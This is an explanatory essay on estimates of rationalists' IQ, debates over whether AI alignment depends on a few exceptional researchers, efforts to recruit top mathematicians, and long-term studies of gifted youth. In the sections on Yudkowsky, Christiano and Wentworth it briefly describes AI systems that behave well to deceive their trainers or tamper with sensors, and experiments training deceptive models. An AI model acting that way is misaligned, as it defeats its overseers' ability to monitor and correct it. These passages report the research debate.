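Above a reported IQ of about 140, the correlation was close to zero (−0.02). Alexander concluded that even official tests are "gobbledygook over 135" and that any higher score should be rounded down. The new test could equally be the problem, since six or seven short tasks may not distinguish between people at the very top. Either way, the data don't support ranking people by differences among very high self-reported scores.

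Jensen had found a second fault in the old conversion, which didn't account for the imperfect correlation between SAT scores and IQ. The correlation is about 0.80 to 0.85, so a person at the 99th percentile on the SAT will usually be at a somewhat lower percentile on an IQ test. With Jensen's new tables, the SAT estimate for LessWrong fell from 140 to 132. Alexander started from an average SAT score of 1446, although the 2014 results give 1471. He settled on an IQ of 128, between the SAT estimate and a lower one based on education, which he admitted he had only eyeballed for LessWrong. He wrote that he might subtract 10 to 15 points from the IQs readers reported in future. For a reported average of 138, that gives a range of 123 to 128.

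### From 138 to 122

*The average rationalist IQ is about 122* applies the Clearer Thinking results more mechanically. The calculation from SAT scores has three steps:

1. The median SAT score in 2014 was 1490, which is 2.42 standard deviations above the population mean.
2. At a correlation of 0.80, the expected IQ is 0.80 × 2.42 = 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, or 100 + 15 × 1.94 = 129.
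3. People who remembered their SAT score did 6 points better than the whole Clearer Thinking sample, so the estimate for all readers is 129 − 6 = 123.

The self-reported IQs give a second estimate. Participants had overstated their IQs by 17 points, so a reported 138 becomes 121. The two estimates average 122.

The post repeats this for each earlier survey with suitable data and gets between 121.5 and 125. The agreement between years is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents reported similar numbers each year and the post corrects them all in the same way. In 2023 the two methods differed more, giving 118 from self-reported IQ and 125 from the SAT.

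Several commenters attacked the second step. Multiplying by 0.80 is correct for a person about whom one knows only the SAT score. It is also correct for a group that somebody chose by SAT score. But nobody joins LessWrong by SAT score. Suppose that people come to the site because of some quality *T*. If the relations are straight lines, the group's averages, measured in standard deviations, follow this rule:

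average IQ = average SAT × (correlation of *T* with IQ) / (correlation of *T* with SAT)

The answer then depends heavily on what *T* is:

| What draws people to LessWrong | Average IQ from the SAT | After subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities that the SAT measures | 129 | 123 |
| Something equally related to SAT and IQ | 136 | 130 |
| The abilities that an IQ test measures | 145 | 139 |

The post's author replied that respondents are also 1.85 standard deviations taller than average, partly because most of them are men. Height correlates with IQ at about 0.2, so if IQ alone drew people to the site, their height would imply an average IQ 9.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is absurd. This rules out the last row of the table, since IQ is plainly not the only thing that draws people in, but it gives no reason to prefer the first row to the second. People who enjoy long essays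 with some mathematics in them are probably strong in the verbal and mathematical skills that the SAT tests, and they probably also have high *g*. The true average is therefore probably between the first two rows, at 123 to 130.

Greenberg's use of education to set the scale is also a weak point, because it assumes that graduates in his sample are as able as the average American graduate. Paid survey-takers averaged 100 on his test, and people who came through social media averaged 121. Differences in education are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so graduates in the two groups probably differed in ability too, in which case they cannot both match the average graduate. People who do online tasks for money may not be of average ability, though Alexander was reassured that they averaged exactly 100.

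In the same study, participants' SAT scores implied an IQ of 124 by Jensen's tables, but the people who remembered those scores averaged only 116 on the test. The estimate of 122 doesn't account for this 8-point gap. People may have overstated their SAT scores, or the tables may give IQs that are too high. In either case, the LessWrong estimate from the SAT should fall by another 8 points, to 115. Alternatively, Greenberg's scale may be 8 points too low. If so, people overstated their IQs by only 9 points, and the estimate from self-reported IQ rises from 121 to 129. The post also leaves out that participants who reported an IQ scored 4 points above the whole sample. With that included, both methods give about 116 if the test's scale is right and about 124 if it is 8 points too low.

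This assumes that LessWrong readers misreport their scores in the same way as the Clearer Thinking participants. They may well be more accurate, since so many named a professional test. Alexander also expected selective memory to matter less in a group where hardly anyone has an embarrassing SAT score.

An average somewhere in the 120s therefore fits the evidence best, but the data are too poor to choose between 122 and 128. Judging by the rationalists they knew, one commenter felt that 120 was about right and another preferred 128, but casual impressions are too imprecise to settle a six-point difference. An average in this range is high but not extraordinary, and is about what one would expect among people with doctorates. About one person in 14 has an IQ of 122 or more, and one in 32 has 128 or more.

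### What share of able people are members

In 2024 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, assumed that Alexander's figure of 128 was correct and asked what share of all highly able people belong to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. titotal thought that about 10,000 people were in some sense members and doubled this to be generous. The comparison group was the 1.2 billion people in the developed world, with an average IQ of 100. titotal assumed a standard deviation of 15 for both groups.

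titotal concluded that the communities contain roughly 1 in 10,000 of the people with IQs above 130. On these assumptions the share is actually about 1 in 3,000, or some 9,000 people out of 27 million, which is still tiny. By the same method, titotal found about 30 times as many people above 130 among the most devoted American fans of Taylor Swift as among American rationalists and effective altruists. Professional skills gave a similar picture. The communities had perhaps 170 of America's 1.3 million lawyers and, for all their interest in computers, about 0.13% of its software engineers.

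People who think alignment needs exceptional minds could object that an IQ of 130 is too low a bar. Raising it to 145 increases the communities' share of the people above it to about 1 in 600, which still leaves more than 99% of them outside the communities. This estimate assumes members' IQs are as widely spread as everyone else's, and it depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where the surveys are least trustworthy.

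A better objection is that most of those people have no interest in alignment. A lawyer with an IQ of 150 who has never heard of the problem does nothing to solve it, and for years few people outside these communities worked on it. titotal partly accepted this, granting that effective altruists may have most of the talent in fields they created. But interests can change, and with millions of able people elsewhere, it makes sense to look for recruits among them. titotal recommended hiring and consulting experts from outside the community.

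titotal doubted the figure of 128 too, asking where the Nobel laureates and famous physicists were if members were so clever. This is a weak argument against an average of 128. Tens of millions of people have IQs at least that high and almost none of them win a Nobel Prize, so one would expect no laureates among 20,000 mostly young people. It has more force against anyone who thinks that membership is itself a sign of exceptional ability.

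### What asking about IQ shows

Communities rarely survey their members' IQs, but this question was one of a great many. Alexander and his successors also asked about finger lengths, blood donation, the probability of alien life and whether respondents had enough mysterious old wizards in their lives. They published unflattering results too. In 2012 Alexander asked what year Thomas Bayes was born and how sure respondents were of their answers. Those who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time, and he called the results "atrocious".

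The reactions to the IQ figures are more revealing. Critics ridiculed the averages, and Alexander defended them at length in several years' survey results. One reader calculated that LessWrong's average IQ had fallen by 7.18 points in 3.7 years. Although an anonymous answer cannot raise any respondent's standing, a high average flatters everyone in the group. In 2024 the organiser asked how much people would pay for five more IQ points, and the median answer was $20,000. More people answered that question (186) than gave their own IQ (66).

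These results show that many members were interested in intelligence and valued it. They are much weaker evidence that members ranked one another by it, because nobody could look up anyone else's score.

In 2011 Alexander asked respondents to estimate the chance that their IQ was above the survey's average. The mean answer was 38%, when it should have been near 50%. Even people whose reported IQs were above the average gave themselves only a 55% chance. Many readers who believed they were far cleverer than the general public apparently suspected that other readers were cleverer still. When the organiser asked a similar question in 2023, the mean answer was 47%.

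## The argument that alignment needs a few exceptional researchers

An average IQ in the 120s would be ample for most kinds of research. Several leading alignment researchers have argued that their problem is different, and that progress on it depends on a very small number of people. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but it has four premises:

1. Alignment has no agreed framework, so nobody can divide the problem into pieces and hand them out.
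2. Progress comes from rare insights that take years to develop, one after another, so adding people does little to speed it up.
3. Researchers get no feedback that would correct weak work, because the failures that matter most will come only with AI systems powerful enough to be deadly.
4. Only people of high ability can tell good work from bad.

If all four premises are true, the field's progress depends on its few best researchers, and funding anyone else achieves little or produces weak work that makes good work harder to find. The premises also reinforce one another. If researchers had reliable feedback, for instance, they could try many ideas and keep what worked, as in most sciences, and it would matter less that good ideas are hard to spot in advance.

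### A problem without an agreed framework

Historians of science call a field pre-paradigmatic when its members have not yet agreed on basic concepts, methods or what would count as a solution. Few people dispute that alignment began this way. One LessWrong commenter described a spectrum from mathematics to chemistry before atomic theory, and put alignment well towards the chemistry end.

That comparison leaves more room for ordinary researchers than it seems to. Before they had atomic theory, chemists spent decades weighing what went into reactions and what came out, and John Dalton built the theory partly on such measurements. Without a framework, nobody knows which work will turn out to matter, but that doesn't mean only a genius can do work that matters.

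One participant in the debate over hiring geniuses changed their mind and decided it was a mistake to assume that only geniuses are useful in a pre-paradigmatic field. They wanted to hire large numbers of doctoral students instead. Four in five would then get short-term research posts, and four in five of those would later get permanent ones.

### Researchers who do not "stack"

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for several years, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each able newcomer with a vision starts in a new direction. He thought Yudkowsky's research programme did not advance Christiano's, and that adding John Wentworth, another independent-minded theorist, would speed up neither. Assistants and administrators, he thought, might double one visionary's pace. Soares had tried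 several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

He didn't think anyone was doing anything wrong. The range of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition worth following, and any two who do will probably have different ones. But the situation worried him. In what he called a "crappy toy model", every visionary's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so finding more visionaries would never produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first one started.

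Soares added that real paths differ in length. Suppose each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One visionary needs 30 years on average, the fastest of four needs 18, and the fastest of nine needs 14. Four people therefore save 12 years, though they don't finish in a quarter of the time. Having more visionaries helps even more if most paths lead nowhere. If each path has an independent one-in-ten chance of working, a lone visionary will probably fail, but at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time. So Soares gives a good reason not to expect quick results from a large team, and also a reason to look for many more visionaries.

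In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woods and Ace make a similar case for bringing in newcomers, because one of them "might be just a year away from making the crucial insight". A reader replied that progress in a field does not closely follow the number of people in it. Both claims may be right, since one newcomer in a hundred could contribute a great deal while the rest add little.

Researchers can also build on much of each other's alignment work without sharing a vision. People who disagree about theory can use the same tool for inspecting a model, or learn from the same failed experiment. Even early conceptual work may benefit from collaboration. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that Einstein worked largely alone before his ideas had a framework, and thought that better collaboration might have sped him up. LessWrong lets people share ideas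 long before they could publish them. But the same commenter pointed out that funders cannot easily decide whom to support if good work looks unproductive for years.

A reader of Soares's post suggested a social reason why researchers don't stack. The first visionaries in a new field tend to attract its young talent, who spend their early years adding details to the founders' ideas. The reader estimated that a demanding new field takes 30 to 40 years to mature. If this is the main obstacle, newcomers who are independent of the founders would be especially valuable.

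### Whether researchers get feedback

The premise about feedback comes mainly from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He grants that people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. He argues that they won't, because a failed attempt with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody alive to try again. He also expects many of the worst problems to be absent from weaker systems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive the people training it.

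Normally, he writes, a bright young scientist ignores the warnings of cynical old veterans, watches a brilliant theory fail, and eventually becomes a cynical veteran too. In alignment, the first major failure would leave no survivors, so researchers would have to foresee their mistakes, which is a much rarer skill than learning from them.

In a reply published the same month, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that Yudkowsky often treated two claims as one. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments before then. He wrote that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions to answer, and standards they could not yet meet for understanding models. They could also study deception in advance, and if they solved it, they could go on to study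 later problems that they would otherwise never see.

Researchers have since trained models to deceive and tested ways of catching them, so Christiano was right that such experiments are possible. The experiments do not settle whether their results will hold for much more capable systems, which was Yudkowsky's main worry.

Christiano conceded that companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so practical failures would not force them to solve it in time. He expected people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, and he agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. But he thought these points made alignment a much harder problem for institutions and only a somewhat harder scientific problem. On that view, careful theorists are valuable, and so are many people running experiments.

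### Wentworth's post-mortem

Wentworth argued in December 2024 that feedback can also mislead, and declared his hopes for the field "basically dead". He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He explains this with invented characters. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could have tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on whatever was easy. Companies do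 something similar when they pick advisers. A chief executive called Sam consults "Eliezer" and "Paul" and endorses the one whose views might let him keep racing to build AGI.

Wentworth thinks people also flinch away from hard problems. In his example, Carol glimpses the central difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), has no idea how to approach it, and within seconds turns back to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part.

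He blames recruitment, saying that EA student clubs had been the main way into alignment for several years and attracted "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". He says physicists who understand the hard parts, by contrast, tend to see ways to start on them right away. He puts the necessary level of "smarts and technical knowledge" at roughly that of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and says people need the ability and knowledge rather than the credential. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit physicists and keep them mostly apart from the existing field.

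This is a demanding standard, but universities employ thousands of physics postdocs, and much of the difference between them and undergraduates comes from study. Wentworth's version is therefore a better argument for recruiting different people than for relying on a few exceptional researchers.

Wentworth offers no data and asks readers to take it as given that most of the field is searching in the wrong place. He says his model of selection would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. It would also apply to a physicist who finds a foothold in some piece of theory, makes progress and keeps going. That physicist looks exactly like Bob unless somebody can tell which work is useful. Wentworth also expects a person who flinches to find a new excuse whenever someone refutes the old one, so a researcher with good reasons for choosing a tractable problem would have little hope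 of persuading him.

Wentworth held up ILIAD, a theory conference, as a model. One of its organisers was flattered but found blanket dismissals of mainstream research "silly", and defended debate as vitally important. Another reader thought people with many kinds of technical degree could work through hard material, and that critical thinking mattered more than technical fluency.

### Who can recognise good work

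Points 38 to 41 of *AGI Ruin* are about the people in the field. In point 38, Yudkowsky writes that almost all of them work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He says the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from apparent progress, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

In point 39 he says that he worked out the dangers "using the null string as input". In programming, a null string is an empty piece of text, and he means that nobody had to argue him into seeing the dangers. He has little hope for people who waited to be persuaded. He cannot teach the ability to notice such dangers unprompted, though he suspects it is related to "security mindset", a habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

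He argues that proven geniuses from other fields would not solve the problem either (point 40). They made their names in fields where it is easy to tell which results are good, and they may do worse in fields where it is hard. They chose fields in which others could see their talent, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lack the ability he is looking for, simply because it is rare. Paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, he argues, and funders could not judge the results without him "standing over their shoulders". He concedes that very talented people, especially interested ones in their twenties who have done the reading, are more likely to contribute than a random person.

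In point 41 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that reading the essay cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. He wrote that nobody else had done so, and concluded that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

In 2009 Yudkowsky had asked for olympiad winners and other young superstars. By 2022 he had much less faith in such success. He even avoided calling AI systems "smart" or "intelligent", because such words seemed to him to "function largely as status synonyms". But even fewer people met his new standard than the old one, and he said he was the only person who could apply it.

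One alignment researcher replied that every core technical idea in the essay had already appeared in work by at least one of four people, including Christiano and the researcher. The researcher matched the technical points to earlier papers and posts, then compared three of the points, chosen mostly at random, in detail. A reader thought one of the three matches was quite inaccurate, and others said nobody else had put the case so frankly in one place. When Yudkowsky asked for difficulties he had missed, the researcher supplied two, both about the limits of checking a model's safety by looking inside it. Yudkowsky encouraged the researcher to write many more, but said he had been aiming for more central problems. He also qualified his remark about the null string, because writers such as Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge had told him the subject was important.

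Christiano thought the essay was mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise. He said that a report on ELK from his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described at least ten difficulties as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten were not in the list. He was judging his own organisation's work, but anyone can compare the two documents. The fact that someone hasn't written such an essay is also weak evidence about their ability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that others might know the material but be unable to write it up clearly, and a sympathetic reader added that anyone else who wrote with so much contempt would have been received badly.

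Like Yudkowsky's 2008 ranking of minds, the premise about recognition lets the people who hold it dismiss any disagreement as a lack of ability. It is also hard to reconcile with the premise about feedback, because if nobody in alignment gets feedback, Yudkowsky has never had any on his own judgement either.

Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were unusually good, they should produce unusually good predictions, and he offered to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky thought relevant. The most relevant of Yudkowsky's past forecasts that Christiano knew of had gone badly. Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

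One defender of the premise compared alignment researchers to English professors, who could tell whether a great mathematician had any talent for writing even though he was far better than them at mathematics. People do have this kind of expertise, but the comparison works best when experts broadly agree. Yudkowsky and Christiano, two of the most respected people in the field, disagree about which alignment work is promising.

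Christiano also argues that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He was writing about people checking proposals from AI systems, but the point applies to human researchers too. A field might need an exceptional researcher to find an idea but only competent ones to confirm that it works.

### How widely to search

Even if only the best person counts, a large, weaker group may be a better place to look than a small, strong one. Suppose a funder can search either a narrow pool of 100 people or a wide pool of 1,000 whose average ability is half a standard deviation (SD) lower. On average, the best of 100 people is 2.5 SD above their pool's mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 SD above theirs. The best person in the wide pool is therefore 2.7 SD above the narrow pool's mean, compared with 2.5 SD for the best person in the narrow pool.

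But the funder has to find that person. If the funder's ratings have a correlation *r* with ability, the expected ability of the top-rated candidate is:

expected ability = pool mean + *r* × (expected maximum for a pool of that size)

| Correlation between ratings and ability | Top-rated of 100 | Top-rated of 1,000, with a mean 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect judgement) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.68 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
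| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A poor judge gains little from the extra candidates but still bears the full effect of the lower average. The two pools are equally good at a correlation of about 0.68. Acquaintances' ratings of intelligence correlate with test scores at only about 0.3, and nobody knows how well anyone's impressions predict performance in alignment research. A funder who must choose one person in advance, mainly from impressions, should therefore prefer the narrow pool.

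This result assumes that ability follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both pools, that the funder judges both equally well, and that the funder backs one person. If ability varied 20% more in the wide pool, that pool would do better even at a correlation of 0.5, by 1.4 to 1.25. If the funder could back ten people and only the best of them counted, the pools would be nearly equal at that correlation, at about 2.2 each. Research output may also be much more unequal than a normal distribution implies. In one debate about hiring, a participant guessed that the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, and that those at the 70th are worse than useless. The participant gave no data, but a gap anywhere near that size would make finding the very best person far more valuable.

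The wide pool is also better if all 1,000 people can try the problem and others can recognise a solution. Prizes for finished work would suit this case. Yudkowsky saw a little more hope in offering large rewards to anyone who produced good work, separate from advance payments to people who looked promising. But he said hardly anyone could judge the work. The choice between a few people and many therefore depends heavily on how well the field can recognise good work once it is done.

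### Paying Terence Tao

Much of the debate about recruiting exceptional people has been about Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, at 31. People in the rationalist community used to joke about paying him to work on alignment, and by 2022 many of them were serious. Suggestions ranged from $500,000 for half of each year to $10 million for a single year, and one person wondered whether anyone had asked him.

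MIRI replied that it would certainly pay Tao if he came to it wanting to work on the problem. But all its advisers said that money cannot get people of his level to work on problems that don't interest them, and attempts with university professors had gone poorly. Supporters of the idea replied that professors are a poor guide to someone like Tao, and that John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the last century, had done contract work for extraordinary sums. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a podcast that he had talked to Tao about it, and imagined an "Avengers assembled" of great scientists once AI became dangerous enough. Others feared that if dozens of strangers emailed Tao, he would reasonably conclude that they were in an echo chamber. A former MIRI recruiter attributed its half-hearted hiring to a lack of strong managers.

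People also disagreed about whether Tao would be good at alignment research. One commenter thought the work needed philosophical curiosity and skill at making predictions in unfamiliar areas. This commenter would have been more enthusiastic if Tao forecast politics as a hobby, and suggested a trial project first. Another found it "absolutely laughable" that a group of safety researchers might turn Tao down when none of them had aligned an AGI. That is a fair complaint about their authority to judge him, but it isn't evidence that he would succeed.

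Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, turned the idea into a detailed plan for a prestigious fellowship. Top researchers would name their dream team, and each member would get perhaps $5 million for a year's work. UCLA might receive a donation for releasing Tao. Colbourn thought a lone genius was more likely to solve alignment than to solve climate change, because for alignment it might be enough for a small group to accept a proof and build it into a single AI system.

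Colbourn acknowledged that the best person in one field is rarely the best in another, as Michael Jordan found when he left basketball for baseball. But he thought past success was still better evidence than none, and he wanted somebody to test Yudkowsky's doubts by trying. He was willing to contribute a significant part of his own wealth. He privately approached people and organisations that could have launched the fellowship, but none took it on. By the time he published, he considered a worldwide halt to AGI development more urgent.

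His most encouraging case was Scott Aaronson, a well-known theorist of quantum computing. Aaronson had said he would work on alignment only if he found an absorbing enough technical problem. Then commenters on his blog asked him directly what would persuade him, OpenAI made him an offer, and he accepted. By contrast, Huawei hired four Fields medallists, who all stayed close to their earlier research.

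The 2025 LessWrong post *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* distinguishes IQ from "consistency of world model", a capacity to build deep theories over many years and notice tiny inconsistencies in them. It argues that IQ helps a person generate ideas and consistency helps in checking them. The post ranks Tao and von Neumann at the top for IQ, and Einstein and "perhaps Eliezer" at the top for consistency. It asks whether a motivated 20-year-old Tao, with Yudkowsky among his mentors, could learn consistency and become a "super-Einstein" for alignment.

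The distinction is plausible, since brilliant people sometimes pursue bad ideas for years. But nobody has a test for how consistent a person's world model is, and the author credits the community's own founder with a consistent one. The author also invited private replies from researchers who feared that naming something Tao could not do would look like "status hacking".

Tao himself was working on something else. In April 2026 he was part of a group with a three-year military research grant to build AI tools for mathematics, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that other mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and mathematical AI start-ups. In July, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal and announced that he was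 joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, and he hoped to use the formal methods of mathematics to make AI safer, according to Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*. Tsimerman called AI safety the most important issue of our time and considered an AI lab the best place to work on it, according to Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

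Tsimerman moved because AI worried him, which fits MIRI's view that interest matters more than money. But his case also shows that a great mathematician can come to care about the problem, so it would be a mistake not to ask such people just because they seem uninterested. It is too early to know whether he will do great alignment work, which is what Yudkowsky doubted.

That month, in the post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician urged LessWrong readers to reach colleagues who might otherwise join AI labs without having thought about the risks. Several people repeated the older argument in bleaker forms in the replies. One long-standing researcher did not think anyone could "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". The researcher wrote that perhaps people lacked the patience to live with an unresolved question for years, or perhaps "we're just not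 high g enough". The researcher roughly estimated that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. Another commenter thought that nobody now in the field seemed able to make progress, and wanted to stop AGI research and work on raising human intelligence instead.

Others in the thread were recruiting. One mathematician had just opened a public collection of problems, organised into eight research agendas, for colleagues who wanted to work on AI safety. The AI models Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of it.

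## Long-term studies of cognitive ability and scientific achievement

Anyone who thinks alignment depends on a few exceptional researchers needs a way to find them, and many rationalists looked to test scores and mathematics contests. Psychologists and economists have followed high scorers in each for decades. Even among very able people, those with higher scores later achieve more in science on average. But most high scorers never do notable research, and most people who reach the top of a field were not among its top performers when they were young.

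### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. School tests cannot rank very able children, because these children all answer nearly everything correctly. Stanley therefore gave the SAT, an exam for 17-year-olds, to children of about 12. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe SMPY as a planned 50-year study with more than 6,000 participants in five cohorts.

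In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quartiles by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, even the bottom quartile had far more doctorates, publications and patents than the general population, in which under 2% earn a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent. The top quartile had done better still. SMPY's researchers also found similar differences among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing, so getting into better universities does not fully explain the high scorers' advantage.

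Doctorates become more common at each level of score. Children who did as well at 12 as the average college-bound school leaver later earned doctorates at 10 times the normal rate, and those in the top 5% at 20 times, according to Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*. For the top 0.01% the figure was about 50 times, as Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, report. They also give figures from earlier studies:

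| Group | Start | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis Terman's gifted children | 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Top 1% in Project Talent, a survey of American pupils | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, top 1% | 1970s | 28% | 24% |
| SMPY, top 0.01% | early 1980s | 52% | 54% |
| Graduate students in leading science programmes | 1992 | 80% | 77% |

The last two rows count medical and law degrees as doctorates. In the first three rows, the selection standard is roughly the same and the men's figure hardly changes, while the women's rises about sixfold. A change in girls' ability between 1920 and 1975 can't explain a rise that large. A high score predicted a doctorate much better for women once they had a fair chance of earning one.

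Outcomes varied widely even among the highest scorers. Lubinski and Benbow describe two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13, nearly all of them with estimated IQs of around 160 or more. By about 40, only 24% of one group and 39% of the other had published a peer-reviewed article, and 15% and 9% held a patent. One member was a professional poker player and another had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court. In a blog post, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a participant who joined SMPY at 11 quotes the totals for two cohorts from the top 1% after four decades. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, but only 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university.

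### Early high scorers and elite graduate students

The 2006 paper also compared 380 people from the top 0.01% with 586 people who were graduate students in 1992 at leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally likely to have a tenure-track post at one of the top 50 universities. Among those with such posts, 22% of the early high scorers were already full professors, compared with 6.5% of the former graduate students.

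Of the former graduate students, 26.6% held at least one patent, compared with 14.5% of the early high scorers and 19.0% of those who had qualified on mathematics. One exam before the age of 13 had identified future professors at good universities about as well as graduate admissions did a decade later, but selecting people who had already committed themselves to science was a better way to identify future patent holders.

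SMPY tried to help the children it studied as well as track them. Nature (2016) reports that Stanley wanted to nurture bright children and improve the odds that they would change the world. Talent searches invited high scorers to summer programmes, where they typically finished a full high school course in three weeks. A good score brought a child better teaching, clever friends and something impressive to show a university. Some of the later difference between high and low scorers may come from these advantages, and comparing quartiles cannot separate their effects from those of ability.

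### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability stops mattering above some level, often put at an IQ of 120. If that were true, a typical LessWrong reader would already have enough ability, and ranking readers further would be pointless. Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from two older studies.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, began following 1,528 gifted Californian children in the early 1920s, most of them with IQs of at least 140. None won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who as boys had scored too low on his test to be included, both later won the physics prize. This is poor evidence against a link between IQ and scientific achievement, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Perhaps one American in a million from that generation won one in science. Even if each of Terman's children had 100 times that chance, the expected number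 of winners among them would be only 0.15.

Around 1950, the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed 64 eminent American scientists and was struck by how completely their work absorbed them. She also gave them unusually hard tests. By her rough conversion, their median verbal IQ was 166 and the lowest was 121. The median suggests that intelligence above 120 still matters, though people often cite the score of 121 as proof that a great scientist needs only to be fairly bright. Half of all people with IQs above 120 score below about 125, so if higher intelligence made no further difference, the typical eminent scientist should score in the 120s. Roe's conversion may have been too generous, and a lifetime of reading probably raised the verbal scores, but those errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of 40 points.

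Lubinski and Benbow reject the threshold outright. They argue that most earlier studies could not have found differences within the top 1%, because doing so requires four things:

- a test hard enough to separate people at that level
- a large sample
- rare achievements to count, since a common one such as a college degree doesn't separate them
- enough years for people to build up expertise

The top 1% also includes over a third of the whole range of IQ scores, starting at about 135. Lubinski cites a 1928 study that followed two groups of eight-year-olds for three years, one with IQs of around 145 and the other around 165. The second group learned markedly more, and the tests were too easy to measure everything they had learned.

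The comparison of SMPY quartiles is strong evidence against an IQ threshold of 120, since everyone in them was well above it. It doesn't show that a few more IQ points matter much for any one person, or that ability matters more than interest or persistence.

People differ in their kinds of ability as well as their overall level. In the late 1970s, 563 SMPY participants also took tests of spatial ability, such as picturing how an object looks when it turns. By age 48, 160 of them had published a refereed article or secured a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work they had produced, and spatial scores explained another 7.5%. People who published in science and engineering tended to be strong in all three abilities, while patent holders were stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning. These findings support Ben Goertzel's doubt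 that Yudkowsky could rank AI researchers on one scale. They also suggest that a recruiter who looks only at SAT scores will overlook people whose main strength is spatial.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Math contest problems are closer to mathematical research than IQ questions are. *Invisible Geniuses*, by the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020), traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth a total of 42 points, and the average score was 16.

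After adjusting for year and country, each extra point a contestant scored was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant with 30 points would be 20 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate than one with 10, and would on average publish about two-thirds more papers and receive more than twice as many citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later success. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments, but the exact multiple is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal.

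This is the best evidence for MIRI's old olympiad standard, and it supports Christiano's view that contests are a useful signal. It also suggests that the differences at the top are real, since everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country. But 78% of contestants never earned a doctorate in mathematics, and Agarwal and Gaule explicitly deny that doing well in such contests is necessary for becoming a successful mathematician. They point out that olympiad problems have known solutions and that contestants must find them very quickly, without books or colleagues. Research also involves deciding what to ask, which is a large part of the work in a field without an agreed framework.

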